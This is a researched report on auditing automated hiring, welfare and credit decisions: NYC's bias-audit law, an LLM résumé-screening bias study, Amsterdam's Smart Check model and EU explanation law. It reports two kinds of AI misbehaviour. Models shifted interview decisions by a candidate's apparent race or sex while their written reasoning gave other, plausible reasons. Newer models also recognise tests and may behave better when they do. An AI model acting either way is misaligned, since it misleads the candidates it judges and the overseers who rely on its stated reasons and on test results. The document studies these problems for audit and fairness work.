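New York City Council's *Local Law 144* (2021) covers software that uses machine learning, statistics or AI to score, classify or make recommendations about job candidates or employees up for promotion. The law applies only if the software is used to "substantially assist or replace" human judgement. The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP), which enforces the law, interprets this phrase narrowly. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) explains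 that a tool counts only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives that output more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule a different conclusion. An employer that treats the score as one of several equally important factors needs no audit, even if another employer has to audit the same tool.

An employer may use a covered tool only if an independent auditor has tested it within the past year. The employer hires the auditor. According to JD Supra's *NYC Publishes Final Rule for AEDT Law and Identifies New Enforcement Date*, the auditor cannot work for the employer, have a financial interest in the tool, or have helped to use, develop or distribute it.

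The employer must publish a summary of the results on its website. It must also tell candidates who live in the city, at least ten business days beforehand, that it will use the tool and which qualifications and characteristics the tool will assess. Candidates can ask for a different selection process, but the employer has to provide one only if another law requires it, for example because of a disability. The fine is up to $500 for a first violation and up to $1,500 for each later one, and each day of unlawful use counts as a separate violation.

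The law does not require anyone to explain how the tool produces its scores. It also sets no pass mark, so an employer can publish very poor results and keep using the tool unless another discrimination law prevents it.

### The impact ratio

Auditors have to report an impact ratio for each sex and each racial or ethnic group, and for combinations such as Black women. The formula, from NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *Notice of Adoption of Final Rule for Local Law 144* (2023), compares each group with the one that the tool selects most often:

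selection rate = people selected / people assessed

impact ratio = selection rate of the group / selection rate of the most selected group

If a tool selects 200 of 500 men and 150 of 500 women, the selection rates are 40% and 30%, and the impact ratio for women is 0.30/0.40 = 0.75. For tools that score people instead of selecting them, auditors replace the selection rate with the share of each group that scores above the median.

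In federal employment law, a ratio below 0.8 is a conventional sign that a practice may be discriminatory. This benchmark, called the four-fifths rule, is only a rule of thumb, so a ratio of 0.75 is a reason to investigate but does not prove discrimination.

The ratio does not depend on how many people the tool assessed. If it selected 8 of 20 men and 6 of 20 women, the ratio would also be 0.75, but this would be weak evidence of bias. If the tool ignored sex, a gap at least this large would arise by chance about 74% of the time, because any split of the 14 selections other than seven men and seven women produces one. With 500 men and 500 women, a gap as large as 200 to 150 would arise by chance only about once in a thousand audits. In the smaller group, selecting one more woman would raise the ratio to 0.875, above the benchmark.

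A high ratio can also hide a real difference. A tool that selects 90% of men and 75% of women has a ratio of 0.83, which meets the benchmark, but it rejects women two and a half times as often as men.

Very small groups can produce misleading ratios, so auditors may leave out any group that makes up less than 2% of the data. Bond, Schoeneck & King's *Notice of Adoption for NYC Automated Employment Decision Tools Law* explains that the published summary must still give the number of applicants in that group, its selection or scoring rate and the reason for leaving it out. But because the limit is a percentage, an auditor with data on 100,000 applicants could leave out a group of 1,900, which is easily large enough for a reliable ratio.

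### Few published audits, and mostly favourable ones

In October and November 2023, 155 Cornell University students searched the websites of 391 employers for the required documents, spending up to 30 minutes on each. *Null Compliance* (2024) reports that they and the researchers found 18 audits and 13 notices to candidates. Of the 267 employers then advertising jobs in the city, 14 had published an audit. Most of the employers in the sample were companies that hire Cornell graduates, so the rates may differ for other kinds of work.

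These figures do not show how many employers broke the law. An employer without a published audit might not use such a tool, might use one that falls outside the law, or might have put the audit where the students could not find it. The researchers call this null compliance, meaning that outsiders can confirm compliance but not a violation. When they wrote to the employers, 26 replied, and 23 said the law did not apply to them. One company said it used such tools elsewhere but not for jobs in New York.

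Only nine of the 386 impact ratios in the published audits that the Cornell study collected were below 0.8. But auditors interviewed for a companion study said that many of the tools on the market, perhaps most, fall below that benchmark. Several had clients who paid for an audit of a covered tool and then decided not to publish it. One employer took down an audit that had shown ratios below 0.8 for two groups, though it may have done so because it had stopped using the tool in the city.

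Employers have a financial reason to withhold a bad result. *Null Compliance* puts the maximum fine for not publishing at $547,500 a year, while a published ratio of 0.6 could become evidence in a discrimination case that costs much more. The nine low ratios out of 386 come from audits that employers were willing to publish, so nobody can infer from them how common biased tools are.

### How the city enforced the law

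The department relied mainly on complaints from the public. This was unlikely to work well even if every complaint reached the right office, because a rejected applicant usually cannot tell whether a covered tool was involved or how it treated other people.

In December 2025, the New York State Comptroller, whose office audits public bodies, published a review of the department's first two years of enforcement and called it "ineffective". According to DLA Piper, 75% of the auditors' test calls to the city's 311 hotline never reached the department. One caller was told to take the complaint to the employer that had supposedly broken the law, as Timko and Schmidt, in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*, report. (Their employer, the consultancy DCI, offers help with bias audits and so stands to gain from stricter enforcement.)

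The department had also reviewed 32 companies that had published audits, and found one problem. The Comptroller's staff examined the same companies and found at least 17 potential violations, involving the quality of the audits, the independence of the auditors, the data and the way companies had published the results. Both reviews covered only companies already known to have published an audit, so neither could have found an employer that used a covered tool and published nothing.

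The department replied that it saw no evidence of widespread violations. Its not seeing any is weak evidence that violations were rare, because few complaints could reach it and its own review found little. It accepted ten of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations and part of another. The recommendations it declined included finding out why so few people complain and setting up ways to look for violations without waiting for complaints.

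Enforcement may have become stricter in 2026 under a new commissioner, Sam Levine, who previously ran consumer protection at the Federal Trade Commission. WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026) describes a larger budget, more staff and a new data analysis division, and advises companies to list their automated hiring tools. The Chief's *As AI threatens workers, NYC moves towards regulation and protections* (2026) reports that Levine's plan for AI emphasises enforcing existing laws. New York City Council's *Local Law 25* (2026) requires a study of how hiring tools and other algorithms affect the city's own employees, but does not change private employers' duties.

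Since January 2026, Illinois has prohibited employers from using AI in ways that have a discriminatory effect, and from using zip codes as a substitute for race or another protected characteristic. From October 2027, Connecticut will require employers to notify candidates. It will not require audits, but courts may take anti-bias testing into account, according to the Washington Legal Foundation's *Regulating AI in Employment Decisions* (2026).

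New York's law depends on other laws to give a bad audit result any consequences. The most important is the federal ban on disparate impact, which covers practices that put a group at an unjustified disadvantage, even unintentionally. In *A Labor Day Prescription for Preserving Fair Employment in the Digital Age*, Burrows (2026), a former chair of the federal agency that enforces this ban, warns that the Trump administration is attacking it. If federal enforcement weakens, employers may have less to fear from publishing a low ratio and less reason to fix the tool.

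### Changing the name on a résumé

An impact ratio compares different people, so a low ratio may reflect differences in their qualifications as well as bias in the tool. Researchers can separate the two by submitting the same résumé under different names. Economists have used this method on human employers for more than 20 years.

Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, applied this method to language models. They took real résumés from IT workers, varied the names and pronouns to suggest a Black or white, male or female candidate, and asked each model whether to offer an interview. Every prompt included one of four instructions against bias, and the main results are averages over the four.

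Each résumé serves as its own comparison, so only the résumés on which the decision changes count as evidence of bias. Suppose a model reads 111 résumés and changes its decision on 18, favouring the Black candidate 15 times and the white candidate 3 times. The gap in interview rates is (15 − 3)/111, or about 11 percentage points. If the names made no difference, a split as uneven as 15 to 3 would occur less than 1% of the time. The same gap between 111 Black applicants and 111 different white applicants would be inconclusive.

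When the test included only a résumé and a short job description, the gaps were close to zero. This agreed with earlier studies in which telling a model not to discriminate had been enough to prevent bias. Karvonen and Marks then added realistic details, such as the company's name, the job's location and text about the company's culture from its careers page. In some tests they also told the model to accept only the top 10% of candidates.

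With these details, gaps of up to 12 percentage points appeared in every model tested. The models consistently favoured Black candidates over white ones and women over men. The racial gap for Mistral Small, an open model, rose from 2 to 11 points. With text from Meta's careers page, GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash had racial gaps of 6 to 9 points when they could answer only yes or no. Removing every phrase about diversity from Meta's text made little difference.

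The gaps were also hard to predict. They disappeared from the three commercial models when Karvonen and Marks asked for a sentence or two of reasoning before the answer, but came back when the prompt also included an instruction to be highly selective. The test with that instruction used the older Claude 3.5 Sonnet because Claude 4 Sonnet rejected almost everyone. An employer who tested one version of the prompt would therefore have learned little about how the models would behave with another.

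An impact ratio divides one group's selection rate by another's, so the same gap in percentage points can produce different ratios. Under a less strict instruction, Claude 4 Sonnet accepted 39% of candidates on average and favoured Black and female candidates by 10 to 11 points. A 10-point gap around that average means rates of 44% and 34%, for an impact ratio of 0.77, which is below the four-fifths benchmark. Rates of 90% and 80% would give a ratio of 0.89, which is above it.

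Hiding candidates' names would not fully solve the problem. When Karvonen and Marks removed the names and added membership of a college's alumni network, the open models favoured candidates from Howard University and Morehouse College, which are historically Black, over those from Georgetown and Emory, which are mostly white. A college can also suggest prestige or other qualities, so this comparison alone does not prove that the models were responding to race.

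### Reasoning that never mentions race or sex

The researchers searched the models' written reasoning for keywords and had GPT-4o review it, and found no case in which a model mentioned race or sex as a reason. They looked most closely at 63 résumés on which Claude 4 Sonnet, using its trained reasoning ability, changed its decision when the candidate's apparent race or sex changed, and found that the model never acknowledged this in its reasoning.

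In one example, Claude 4 Sonnet evaluated the same military IT specialist's résumé under two names. It accepted Tamika Williams, writing that her technical skills would transfer to a private company. It rejected Todd Baker, giving as one reason that he had not worked at a modern technology company. Either explanation would look reasonable on its own.

These models can screen a résumé without writing out their reasoning, so an explanation that omits an influence on the decision is less surprising here than in a long calculation. A recruiter therefore cannot rule out bias by reading an AI tool's reasons for rejecting a candidate, however sensible they sound. Researchers detected the bias only by comparing decisions across many matched résumés.

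### Editing the model's representation of race and sex

To reduce the gaps, Karvonen and Marks changed the models' activations with a method called affine concept editing. For each layer, they recorded the average activations for texts about Black people and for texts about white people, and used the difference, after some rescaling, to define a direction u of length 1. They then found the midpoint b between the two groups' average positions along that direction. While the model reads a résumé, the method replaces each activation vector v with

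v′ = v − (v·u − b)u

where v·u is the position of v along the direction. If the two averages are 1 and 3, b is 2. An activation at 3.4 moves to 2, and so does one at 0.7, while everything at right angles to u stays the same. Steering, by contrast, usually shifts every activation by the same amount and would preserve the difference between the two candidates. Karvonen and Marks edited the directions for race and sex together, in every layer and at every token.

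This reduced the gaps to less than 1 point in most tests and less than 2.5 points in all of them. The researchers had found the directions using short invented scenarios, but the edit also worked on real résumés. It reduced the gap between colleges too, although the directions came from texts that stated or suggested race in other ways. The smaller gap between colleges is the best evidence that the models had inferred race from the college.

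The edit had some cost, which varied between models:

| Model | Score on a general knowledge test | Candidates accepted with realistic details |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral Small 24B | 79.9% → 79.8% | 39.7% → 32.9% |
| Gemma-2 27B | 75.7% → 75.2% | 79.6% → 79.3% |
| Gemma-3 27B | 77.3% → 76.2% | 83.1% → 86.7% |
| Gemma-3 12B | 73.2% → 69.5% | 53.5% → 67.0% |

Karvonen and Marks attribute the changes in acceptance mainly to the removal of bias, but the edit probably also made the smaller Gemma-3 model more lenient in some other way. If a model accepts one group 12 points more often than another of the same size, raising the second group to the level of the first lifts the average acceptance rate by only 6 points. Doing this for both race and sex would lift it by about 12 points, but the actual rise was 13.5. An employer would want to know about any added leniency before using the edited model.

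The researchers also looked for signs of bias before it appeared in decisions. Using sparse autoencoders, they found that models tended to show larger gaps later when features related to race or sex had more influence on the answer. They did not draw a firm conclusion, because they had studied only a few models and could have picked out a pattern by accident. An attempt to predict which anti-bias instructions would fail gave inconsistent results.

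Comparing the model's decisions revealed a gap that its written reasoning did not mention, but could not show where in the model the gap came from. Editing the activations showed that the decisions depended on information along the directions for race and sex. The researchers then had to compare decisions again to confirm that the edit had worked, because the edit alone showed only that they had changed the model's internals.

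Most employers could repeat only part of this work. Anyone who can submit résumés to a model can swap the names on them, but editing activations requires white-box access. Karvonen and Marks tested the edit only on open models. An employer that pays for access to Claude or GPT would have to rely on the developer to make the edit.

These experiments also leave out much of real hiring. The prompts usually had no detailed job description, the résumés came from one field, and the comparisons covered only Black and white, male and female candidates. An earlier large study, which Karvonen and Marks cite, included job descriptions and locations and found gaps of only 1 to 2 points. The models date from 2024 and 2025, so the gaps may differ in size or direction in the models employers use now.

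### What an outcome audit misses

A bias audit under Local Law 144 must use historical data from the assessment of real candidates, according to Inside Privacy's *NYC Artificial Intelligence Rule to Take Effect July 5, 2023*. This gives it an advantage over most tests of language models, because a model that behaves better when it recognises a test cannot change decisions it has already made. Newer models recognise tests much more often, so this advantage is growing. A name-swapping experiment lacks this advantage unless the researchers can make the applications indistinguishable from real ones.

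The law requires audits to cover race and sex, but not age or disability. The first federal case about algorithmic hiring bias, settled in 2023, concerned software that automatically rejected older applicants. That software could have had excellent results in an audit of race and sex. Even for the groups that the law lists, the audits in the Cornell study left out 20% of the impact ratios because the groups were too small, and most of the missing ratios were for Indigenous people.

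An employer can also rely on data pooled from several users of the same tool, as long as it contributes its own. Suppose ten employers each assess 100 men and 100 women. Nine of them select 40 of each, but the tenth selects 40 men and only 20 women, so its impact ratio is 0.5. Together, the ten employers select 400 of 1,000 men and 380 of 1,000 women. The pooled ratio is therefore 0.95, which hides the tenth employer's disparity.

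An audit can become outdated long before the year ends. The Mistral model's gap rose from 2 to 11 points when the researchers added a description of the company to the prompt, although the model itself had not changed. A recruiter could make the same change in a minute. An audit of last year's decisions would not cover it, and with yearly audits the bias could affect candidates for months before the next check.

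Equal selection rates do not show that a tool chooses well either. A tool that picked candidates at random would have impact ratios close to 1 in a large enough sample. Burrows argues that, under civil rights law, the more basic question about any screening device is whether it measures what the job requires. An auditor can answer that only with evidence about how candidates perform at work. Definitions of fairness may also conflict once that evidence is available, as they did for Amsterdam's welfare-fraud model.

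An average can almost entirely hide rare or deliberate misconduct. For example, a tool might select 4,000 of 10,000 men but only 3,950 of 10,000 women because a hidden rule rejects 50 otherwise successful women who once sued an employer. The impact ratio for women would be 3,950/4,000, or 0.99. To find the rule, an auditor would have to submit matched applications that differ only in whether the candidate had sued an employer, and would have little reason to do so without already suspecting such a rule.

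## Amsterdam's interpretable welfare-fraud model

Amsterdam built a tool called Smart Check (*Slimme Check*) that scored welfare applications to select those that staff should investigate. People could read the tool in full, and the city also tested its outcomes. The city tried it on real applicants in 2023 and then abandoned it.

The investigative newsroom Lighthouse Reports, MIT Technology Review and the Dutch newspaper Trouw obtained several versions of the model through a public records request. Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* describes the journalists' tests, and Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam’s High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025) presents the views of the people involved.

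An investigation can be harsh. Officials may demand bank records or visit an applicant's home, and in more than half of cases they find no wrongdoing. The Dutch government had also resigned in 2021 over a scandal involving an algorithm for childcare benefits, in which the authorities wrongly accused nearly 35,000 parents of fraud. Amsterdam wanted to investigate fewer people and find real problems in a larger share of them. According to Trouw's *Amsterdam Wanted To Use AI To Make Social Assistance Fairer* (2025), the main purpose was to keep people out of debt, because anyone who receives too much has to pay it back.

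### A score made of readable parts

Smart Check was an explainable boosting machine, a type of model that gives each input its own curve and adds up the results. In its basic form, with Smart Check's 15 inputs, the formula is

score = σ(β + f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + … + f₁₅(x₁₅))

where β is a constant and σ is the function that a linear probe also uses to get a score between 0 and 1. In place of a probe's fixed weights, each input has a curve f, which can bend. All the curves start flat. The training procedure takes one input, fits a small decision tree to the errors that remain, adds a fraction of the result to that input's curve and moves on to the next input. After many rounds, anyone can plot the 15 curves and read them. (Some models of this type also have terms for pairs of inputs, which people can read as tables.)

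Suppose the constant is −0.3 and an applicant gets +0.5 for having received benefits before, −0.2 for assets, +0.4 for having several addresses on file and nothing for the other inputs. The total is 0.4, which converts to a score of 0.60. Smart Check flagged applications that scored above 0.56, so it would flag this one. Without the 0.4 for addresses, the score would be 0.50 and Smart Check would not flag it. This explanation is exact because the model computes the score by adding these same numbers. The curves also show what the score would be with different assets or fewer addresses, which a SHAP score cannot show.

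The city left out gender, nationality and age, and tried to avoid inputs such as postcodes that can stand in for ethnicity. But a curve gives the same score to every applicant with the same input, so it does not show which groups the model will wrongly flag more often. If 30% of innocent applicants in one group have several addresses, and only 10% in another, the +0.4 for having several addresses will produce more wrong flags in the first group. An auditor needs data about the applicants as well as the model to discover this.

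The journalists faced this problem even though they had the code. Data protection law prevented the city from giving them individual records, so they designed tests for the city to run and received only the totals. Lighthouse Reports found no sign that anyone had altered the numbers, but the city could not exactly reproduce some of its own earlier results.

### The first bias test

The city trained the model on 3,400 past investigations. Sennay Ghebreab of the University of Amsterdam, whose laboratory the city consulted, warned that if caseworkers had made more mistakes about one ethnic group, the model could learn to repeat them. The city admitted that its label for these cases, "investigation worthy", was open to interpretation.

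In May 2022, the city's analysts ran the model on applications from the previous year. Staff then reinvestigated the flagged cases, with no consequences for the applicants, to see which flags were wrong. Lighthouse Reports calculated four measures for this original model:

| Measure | Dutch | Non-Dutch |
|---|---|---|
| Share of all applicants flagged | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| Share of all applicants wrongly flagged | 13.7% | 17.7% |
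| Share of blameless applicants wrongly flagged (false positive rate) | 25.9% | 43.9% |
| Share of flags that were wrong (false discovery rate) | 39.6% | 33.3% |

The model treated non-Dutch applicants worse on the first three measures and Dutch applicants worse on the fourth, where a flag against a Dutch applicant was more likely to be a mistake. The impact ratio in hiring audits makes the same kind of comparison as the first measure. The city chose the second measure because it wanted each group to bear an equal share of needless investigations.

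By the city's measure, the model was also nearly twice as likely to wrongly flag people with a non-Western nationality as people with a Western one, and 14% more likely to wrongly flag men than women. The city ran the same test on its caseworkers, which developers rarely do, and found that they were more likely to wrongly flag women and Dutch nationals.

### Why fairness measures conflict

The measures disagree partly because the groups differ in their base rate, meaning the share of applicants who merit investigation. In 2017, while studying the COMPAS risk tool, the statistician Alexandra Chouldechova published an identity that connects the base rate p with three kinds of accuracy:

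FPR = p/(1−p) × (1−PPV)/PPV × (1−FNR)

FPR is the false positive rate. PPV is the positive predictive value, the share of flagged cases that merit investigation. FNR is the false negative rate, the share of cases meriting investigation that the model misses.

Suppose that PPV is 0.6 and FNR is 0.4 in two groups of 1,000 people. In the first group, the base rate is 0.5, so 500 people merit investigation and the model flags 300 of them. Since only 60% of its flags are correct, it also flags 200 of the 500 blameless people, a false positive rate of 40%. In the second group, the base rate is 0.2, so the model correctly flags 120 of the 200 people who merit investigation and wrongly flags 80 of the 800 who are blameless, a false positive rate of 10%. A blameless person is therefore four times as likely to be flagged in the first group as in the second, even though flags are equally reliable in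 both.

Therefore, if base rates differ, a useful model that sometimes flags people wrongly cannot have the same PPV, FNR and FPR in every group. The figures for Amsterdam's original model imply base rates of about 47% for Dutch applicants and 60% for non-Dutch applicants. If the Dutch base rate had also been 60%, with the same PPV and FNR, the Dutch FPR would have been about 43%, almost the same as for non-Dutch applicants. But these base rates come from the judgements of city staff. If staff judged non-Dutch applicants more harshly, part of the difference in base rates comes from bias, and the size of that part cannot be calculated from the identity.

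Reducing bias on one measure does not always increase it on another, although Lighthouse Reports concluded that it does. A perfect model would wrongly flag nobody in either group and would also narrow the gap between the two groups' flag rates from 18 percentage points to 13. A trade-off becomes unavoidable once developers cannot make a model more accurate and must choose who bears its remaining errors.

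### Reweighting the training data

Smart Check's developers knew the city would cancel the project if they could not correct the bias, so they changed how much each past case counted in training. Among cases that had merited investigation, they gave more weight to people with Western nationalities and less to people with non-Western ones. Among the other cases, they did the reverse.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that 60 of 100 non-Western cases and 40 of 100 Western cases had merited investigation. Weighting each of those 60 non-Western cases by 50/60 and each of the other 40 by 50/40 makes each set count as 50. Weighting the Western cases to 50 and 50 as well gives the two groups the same rate of merited investigations in training. The model still does not use nationality as an input, but training produces different curves for the inputs it does use.

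After this change, the model wrongly flagged almost equal shares of Western and non-Western applicants. But the gap in the false discovery rate, the share of flags that are wrong, grew substantially. Such a gap can exist when a model flags different shares of each group. For example, if it flags 50% of one group and 30% of another, and wrongly flags 15% of each group, then 30% of the flags in the first group are wrong, compared with 50% in the second.

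The correction also had a side effect that the city had not tested for. Full-time parents had already been more likely than other applicants to be wrongly flagged, and the correction widened that gap. Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised the city informally, had warned officials in writing that equal treatment of migrants overall would not guarantee fair treatment of, say, migrant women, and that such biases would be hard to detect.

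The city's data protection officer, the Amsterdam Personal Data Commission and the consultancy Deloitte approved the project. In internal tests, the model was 20% more accurate than caseworkers. Paul de Koning, who managed the pilot, told the journalists that the work could continue "because it was fair".

The Participation Council, a 15-member committee that includes benefit recipients and their advocates, had already rejected the plan. Its objections led the city to use fewer inputs and to drop age. In March 2022, it called on the city to end the experiment, which it considered disproportionate because only about 3% of applications were fraudulent. *Guidelines for citizen participation on AI*, a city web page on openresearch.amsterdam, credits the council with "valuable input" on Smart Check but does not mention that it wanted the project stopped.

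### The live pilot

The pilot ran for several months in spring and summer 2023. Smart Check scored 1,582 applications and flagged 408, or 26%, according to Çapkurt's (2025) article on legal protection against risk profiling, *Rechtsbescherming tegen risicoprofilering op basis van de AVG*. Staff went through a checklist for each flagged application before deciding whether to pass it on for a full investigation. A different official made the final decision on the benefit.

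The model was supposed to reduce the number of investigations, but it mostly increased them. Lighthouse Reports suspects the threshold of 0.56 was too low. More than half the training cases had merited investigation, while caseworkers normally flagged only about 7% of the welfare population. A score of 0.60 can mean a 60% chance of a real problem only among people similar to the training cases. If half the training cases involved a real problem but only 7% of applicants do, the same evidence implies a chance of about 10%. The curves would still show exactly how the model arrived at 0.60. A higher threshold could have corrected this.

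The bias was harder to explain. Women were now 22% more likely than men to be wrongly flagged, and Dutch applicants more likely than non-Dutch ones, the reverse of the first test. But the gap between women and men may be due to chance. If about 200 of the 408 flags were wrong, and equal numbers of men and women applied, a 22% gap would mean that about 110 women and 90 men were wrongly flagged. A split at least this uneven would occur about 18% of the time if both were equally likely to be wrongly flagged.

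Accounts also differ on how well the model chose cases. The journalists report that it was no better than caseworkers at finding applications that merited investigation. Çapkurt, vice-chair of the Amsterdam Personal Data Commission, cites a letter in which the city told its council that the model had been more effective. A direct comparison would require caseworkers to review the same applications independently. Pulitzer Center describes such a review, but Lighthouse Reports writes that the model had fully replaced the old process.

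### The return to caseworkers

De Koning and others wanted about one more year to improve the model, but Rutger Groot Wassink, the city official in charge of social affairs, stopped the pilot in November 2023. He later said he would have found it very difficult to justify an algorithm with "enormous bias". The city estimated it had spent about €500,000, plus €35,000 for Deloitte.

The city's formal reason for stopping was that it could not rule out bias with certainty. Çapkurt objects that nobody ever can, and that the question is how much bias is acceptable and how to minimise the undesirable kinds. By the city's standard, it should also have stopped using its caseworkers, whose decisions its own test had found to be biased. Loek Berkers, a data scientist who worked on the model, called the outcome "a bit like no decision". The city has promised a report on bias among its staff but has postponed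 it several times.

Anke van der Vliet of the Participation Council agreed that the old process discriminates and added that the council had always said so. She and other advocates would have preferred the city to deal with the rising cost of living and its own distrust of people on welfare. Harry Bodaar, the city's welfare policy adviser, said the city would not use AI to assess welfare applications again. The city's public Algorithm Register entry for the model, *Researchworthiness*, lists it as out of use but still includes claims from before the pilot that the model treats most groups more equally than the old process and selects cases better than staff.

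### Why the test results did not carry over

Smart Check calculated scores the same way in the pilot as in the tests of the reweighted model, so the change in bias must have come from the applicants, from how staff judged the flags, or from chance. Suppose that equal shares of blameless Dutch and non-Dutch applicants had several addresses in the test data, but that in 2023 a larger share of the Dutch applicants did. The model's curve for addresses would be the same and the explanation of each score would still be exact, but Dutch applicants would get more of the wrong flags.

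An explanation of a more capable system, however complete, has the same limitation because it describes the system and not the people who will use it or be judged by it. Even the accuracy proofs for small transformers hold only for a stated mix of inputs. Developers therefore also need to measure outcomes in use, as Amsterdam did, and to start on a small scale while they can still stop. With language models, they also have to allow for evaluation awareness, which was not a problem with Smart Check.

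## Explanation and monitoring duties in European Union law

Amsterdam chose a model that people could read, but many organisations score people with less readable ones, and European Union (EU) law may still require them to explain the result. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved" when a computer alone makes a decision that has legal or similarly serious effects on them. The EU's 2024 AI Act adds duties to explain and monitor AI systems in sensitive uses such as credit and hiring.

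### A refusal over €10 a month

The leading case on the GDPR right began in Austria, when a mobile phone operator refused a €10-a-month contract to a customer the courts call CK. The credit agency Dun & Bradstreet had assessed her automatically and judged her insufficiently creditworthy. The Austrian data protection authority ordered the agency to explain its logic. The agency argued that a trade secret exempted it from saying more, but a federal court ruled against it in October 2019. CK had learned little more than her score and that the agency had given certain social and demographic data "equal weighting".

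Dun & Bradstreet gave CK no further information after the ruling. The City of Vienna, which had to enforce the ruling, decided that the company had already done enough to comply, and CK went to court again. The Vienna court noticed that the information she had received showed very good credit standing, although the actual assessment had led to the refusal. It asked the Court of Justice of the European Union what the law required, and the Court answered in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), more than five years after the first ruling.

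Suppose, as a hypothetical example, that the agency scores four factors out of 100, CK gets 95, 95, 30 and 100, and the operator refuses anyone whose overall score is below 60. With equal weights, her score is 80 and she gets the contract. If the third factor, say her address, counts for 70% and the others for 10% each, her score is 50 and the operator refuses her. The "equal weighting" explanation would then be plausible but unfaithful. CK could tell that something was wrong only because the refusal contradicted the explanation. If equal weighting had also given her a score below 60, she would have had no reason to doubt it.

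Although it was the operator that had refused CK a contract, she could demand an explanation from the agency because of an earlier ruling on SCHUFA, a German credit agency. Arthur Cox's *How much information needs to be provided to data subjects* explains that, under that ruling, a score is itself an automated decision if another company "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to offer a contract.

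### What the agency has to tell her

The Court of Justice ruled that CK has a right to an explanation of the "procedure and principles actually applied" to her data. The explanation has to let her see which of her personal data the agency used. It also has to be concise and easy to understand, so a complex mathematical formula or a detailed description of every step is not enough on its own. The complexity of a system does not excuse a company from explaining it. The Court added that the Vienna court could accept an explanation of how much the result would have changed if her personal data had been different.

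Attribution scores are poorly suited to telling a person how a change in her income would affect a model's output, since income can receive the same score in two models that respond in opposite ways to a raise. The agency could instead change the income figure in her data, run the model again and tell her how the output changed.

But a company can choose which true statement to offer. Suppose CK is 5 points short, €300 more in monthly income would add 6 points, and a different postcode would add 10. The agency could truthfully tell her that she would have passed with €300 more a month. She would not learn from this that her address had counted against her even more, though she might have better grounds to contest the use of her address. Under the ruling, the agency would also have to disclose that it had used her address, but perhaps not how much it mattered.

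### Who can check the explanation

An expert appointed by the Vienna court thought CK needed the formula, her value for each factor and the ranges within which different data get the same value. So that CK could verify these, the expert also wanted a list of the scores that the agency had calculated by the same rule in the six months before and after hers. If a score is a weighted sum of four factors, one can calculate the weights from the factor values and scores of four sufficiently different people, then check them against a fifth person's values and score.

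The Court of Justice did not give CK a right to see all of this. If a company believes the information contains trade secrets or other people's personal data, it must give it to the data protection authority or a court, which decides case by case how much the applicant may see. The Court found that the GDPR does not allow a rule like Austria's, which generally denied access whenever it would compromise a trade secret.

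An independent person can therefore check a secret formula, but the applicant must trust that person to do it properly. The expert's list would also be much less useful for a neural network, because nobody could work out the network's weights from a few scores. An official would do better to run altered applications through the system.

### What the AI Act adds

Suppose the operator refused CK today and the score came from an AI system. The AI Act covers systems that infer how to produce their outputs, so a simple formula written by hand may fall outside it, though the GDPR would still apply. The Act classes AI that assesses people's creditworthiness as high-risk, along with most hiring tools and systems that decide who gets public benefits. Its duties fall on the provider, which develops a system and markets it under its own name, and on the deployer, which uses it.

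| Duty | Who must act | Who checks |
|---|---|---|
| Article 13: instructions that let the deployer interpret the output | Provider | Market surveillance authority |
| Article 14: effective human oversight | Provider designs for it; deployer assigns trained staff | Market surveillance authority |
| Article 72: monitoring the system in use | Provider | Market surveillance authority |
| Article 73: reporting serious incidents | Provider | Market surveillance authority, which must act within seven days |
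| Article 86: explaining a decision to the person affected | Deployer | Market surveillance authority, if the person complains |

National market surveillance authorities enforce the Act; for banks, the authority is usually the financial supervisor. Before a credit-scoring system goes on sale, its provider assesses for itself whether the system complies. Among the sensitive uses listed in Annex III, only biometric systems may need an outside assessor.

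The European Commission's text of Article 13 requires the instructions to state the system's accuracy and any foreseeable risks. They need to cover its performance for particular groups only "when appropriate", and its ability to explain its output only "where applicable". A provider whose system cannot explain its output might therefore claim that it has nothing to describe, but it would still have to make the system transparent enough for the deployer to interpret that output.

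Under Article 14, the people who oversee a system must be able to overrule it. According to *EU AI Act human oversight*, they must also be able to understand its limitations and monitor its operation, and the deployer must give them training, authority and support. But an overseer who reads only the reasons an AI tool gives may see no reason to overrule it, as with Todd Baker's résumé.

Under Article 86 of the AI Act (European Commission consolidated text), the applicant herself can ask the deployer for "clear and meaningful explanations" of the AI system's role in the decision and the decision's main elements. The GDPR right requires a decision based solely on automated processing, but Article 86 also applies when an employee decides with the help of an AI system. Article 86 applies only where no other EU law gives the same right, and a piece published by the research programme AlgoSoc argues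 that this may limit its practical effect.

CK's case also shows a possible gap in Article 86 of the AI Act, which covers decisions "taken by the deployer". The agency calculated the score, and the operator made the decision. The agency could argue that it made no decision, and the operator could argue that it bought a score and never used the AI system. The SCHUFA ruling closed a similar gap in the GDPR, but it did not concern the AI Act.

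### What applies in December 2026

Most of these duties were due to start on 2 August 2026. In July, the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. The rules in Articles 13 and 14 will now apply from 2 December 2027 to credit scoring and the other uses in Annex III, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products such as medical devices. Taylor Wessing's *Obligations on deployers* describes deployers' duty to tell people that high-risk AI is involved in decisions about them. This duty is delayed too, so until it applies, CK might not know that there was an AI system to ask about.

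The amendments did not postpone Articles 72, 73 and 86, which are in a different chapter. A&O Shearman's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) notes that the remaining provisions the amendments had not delayed still applied from 2 August 2026. Formally, then, CK could already demand an explanation under Article 86.

She would probably not succeed. The rules that define which systems are high-risk are in the postponed part of the Act, so the operator could argue that no system legally counts as high-risk yet. Under the amended Article 111, the Act applies to high-risk systems already on the market before the starting date only if their design changes significantly afterwards. The deadline for official guidance on monitoring plans is 2 September 2027, which suggests legislators did not expect monitoring to begin much before December of that year.

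The exemption for older systems covers new copies of the same model as well as those already sold, and for private companies it has no end date as long as the design stays the same. The Future of Privacy Forum's *EU AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026) shows that systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 even if their design has not changed. A welfare office could therefore owe people an explanation under the Act before a phone company with an equally old system does.

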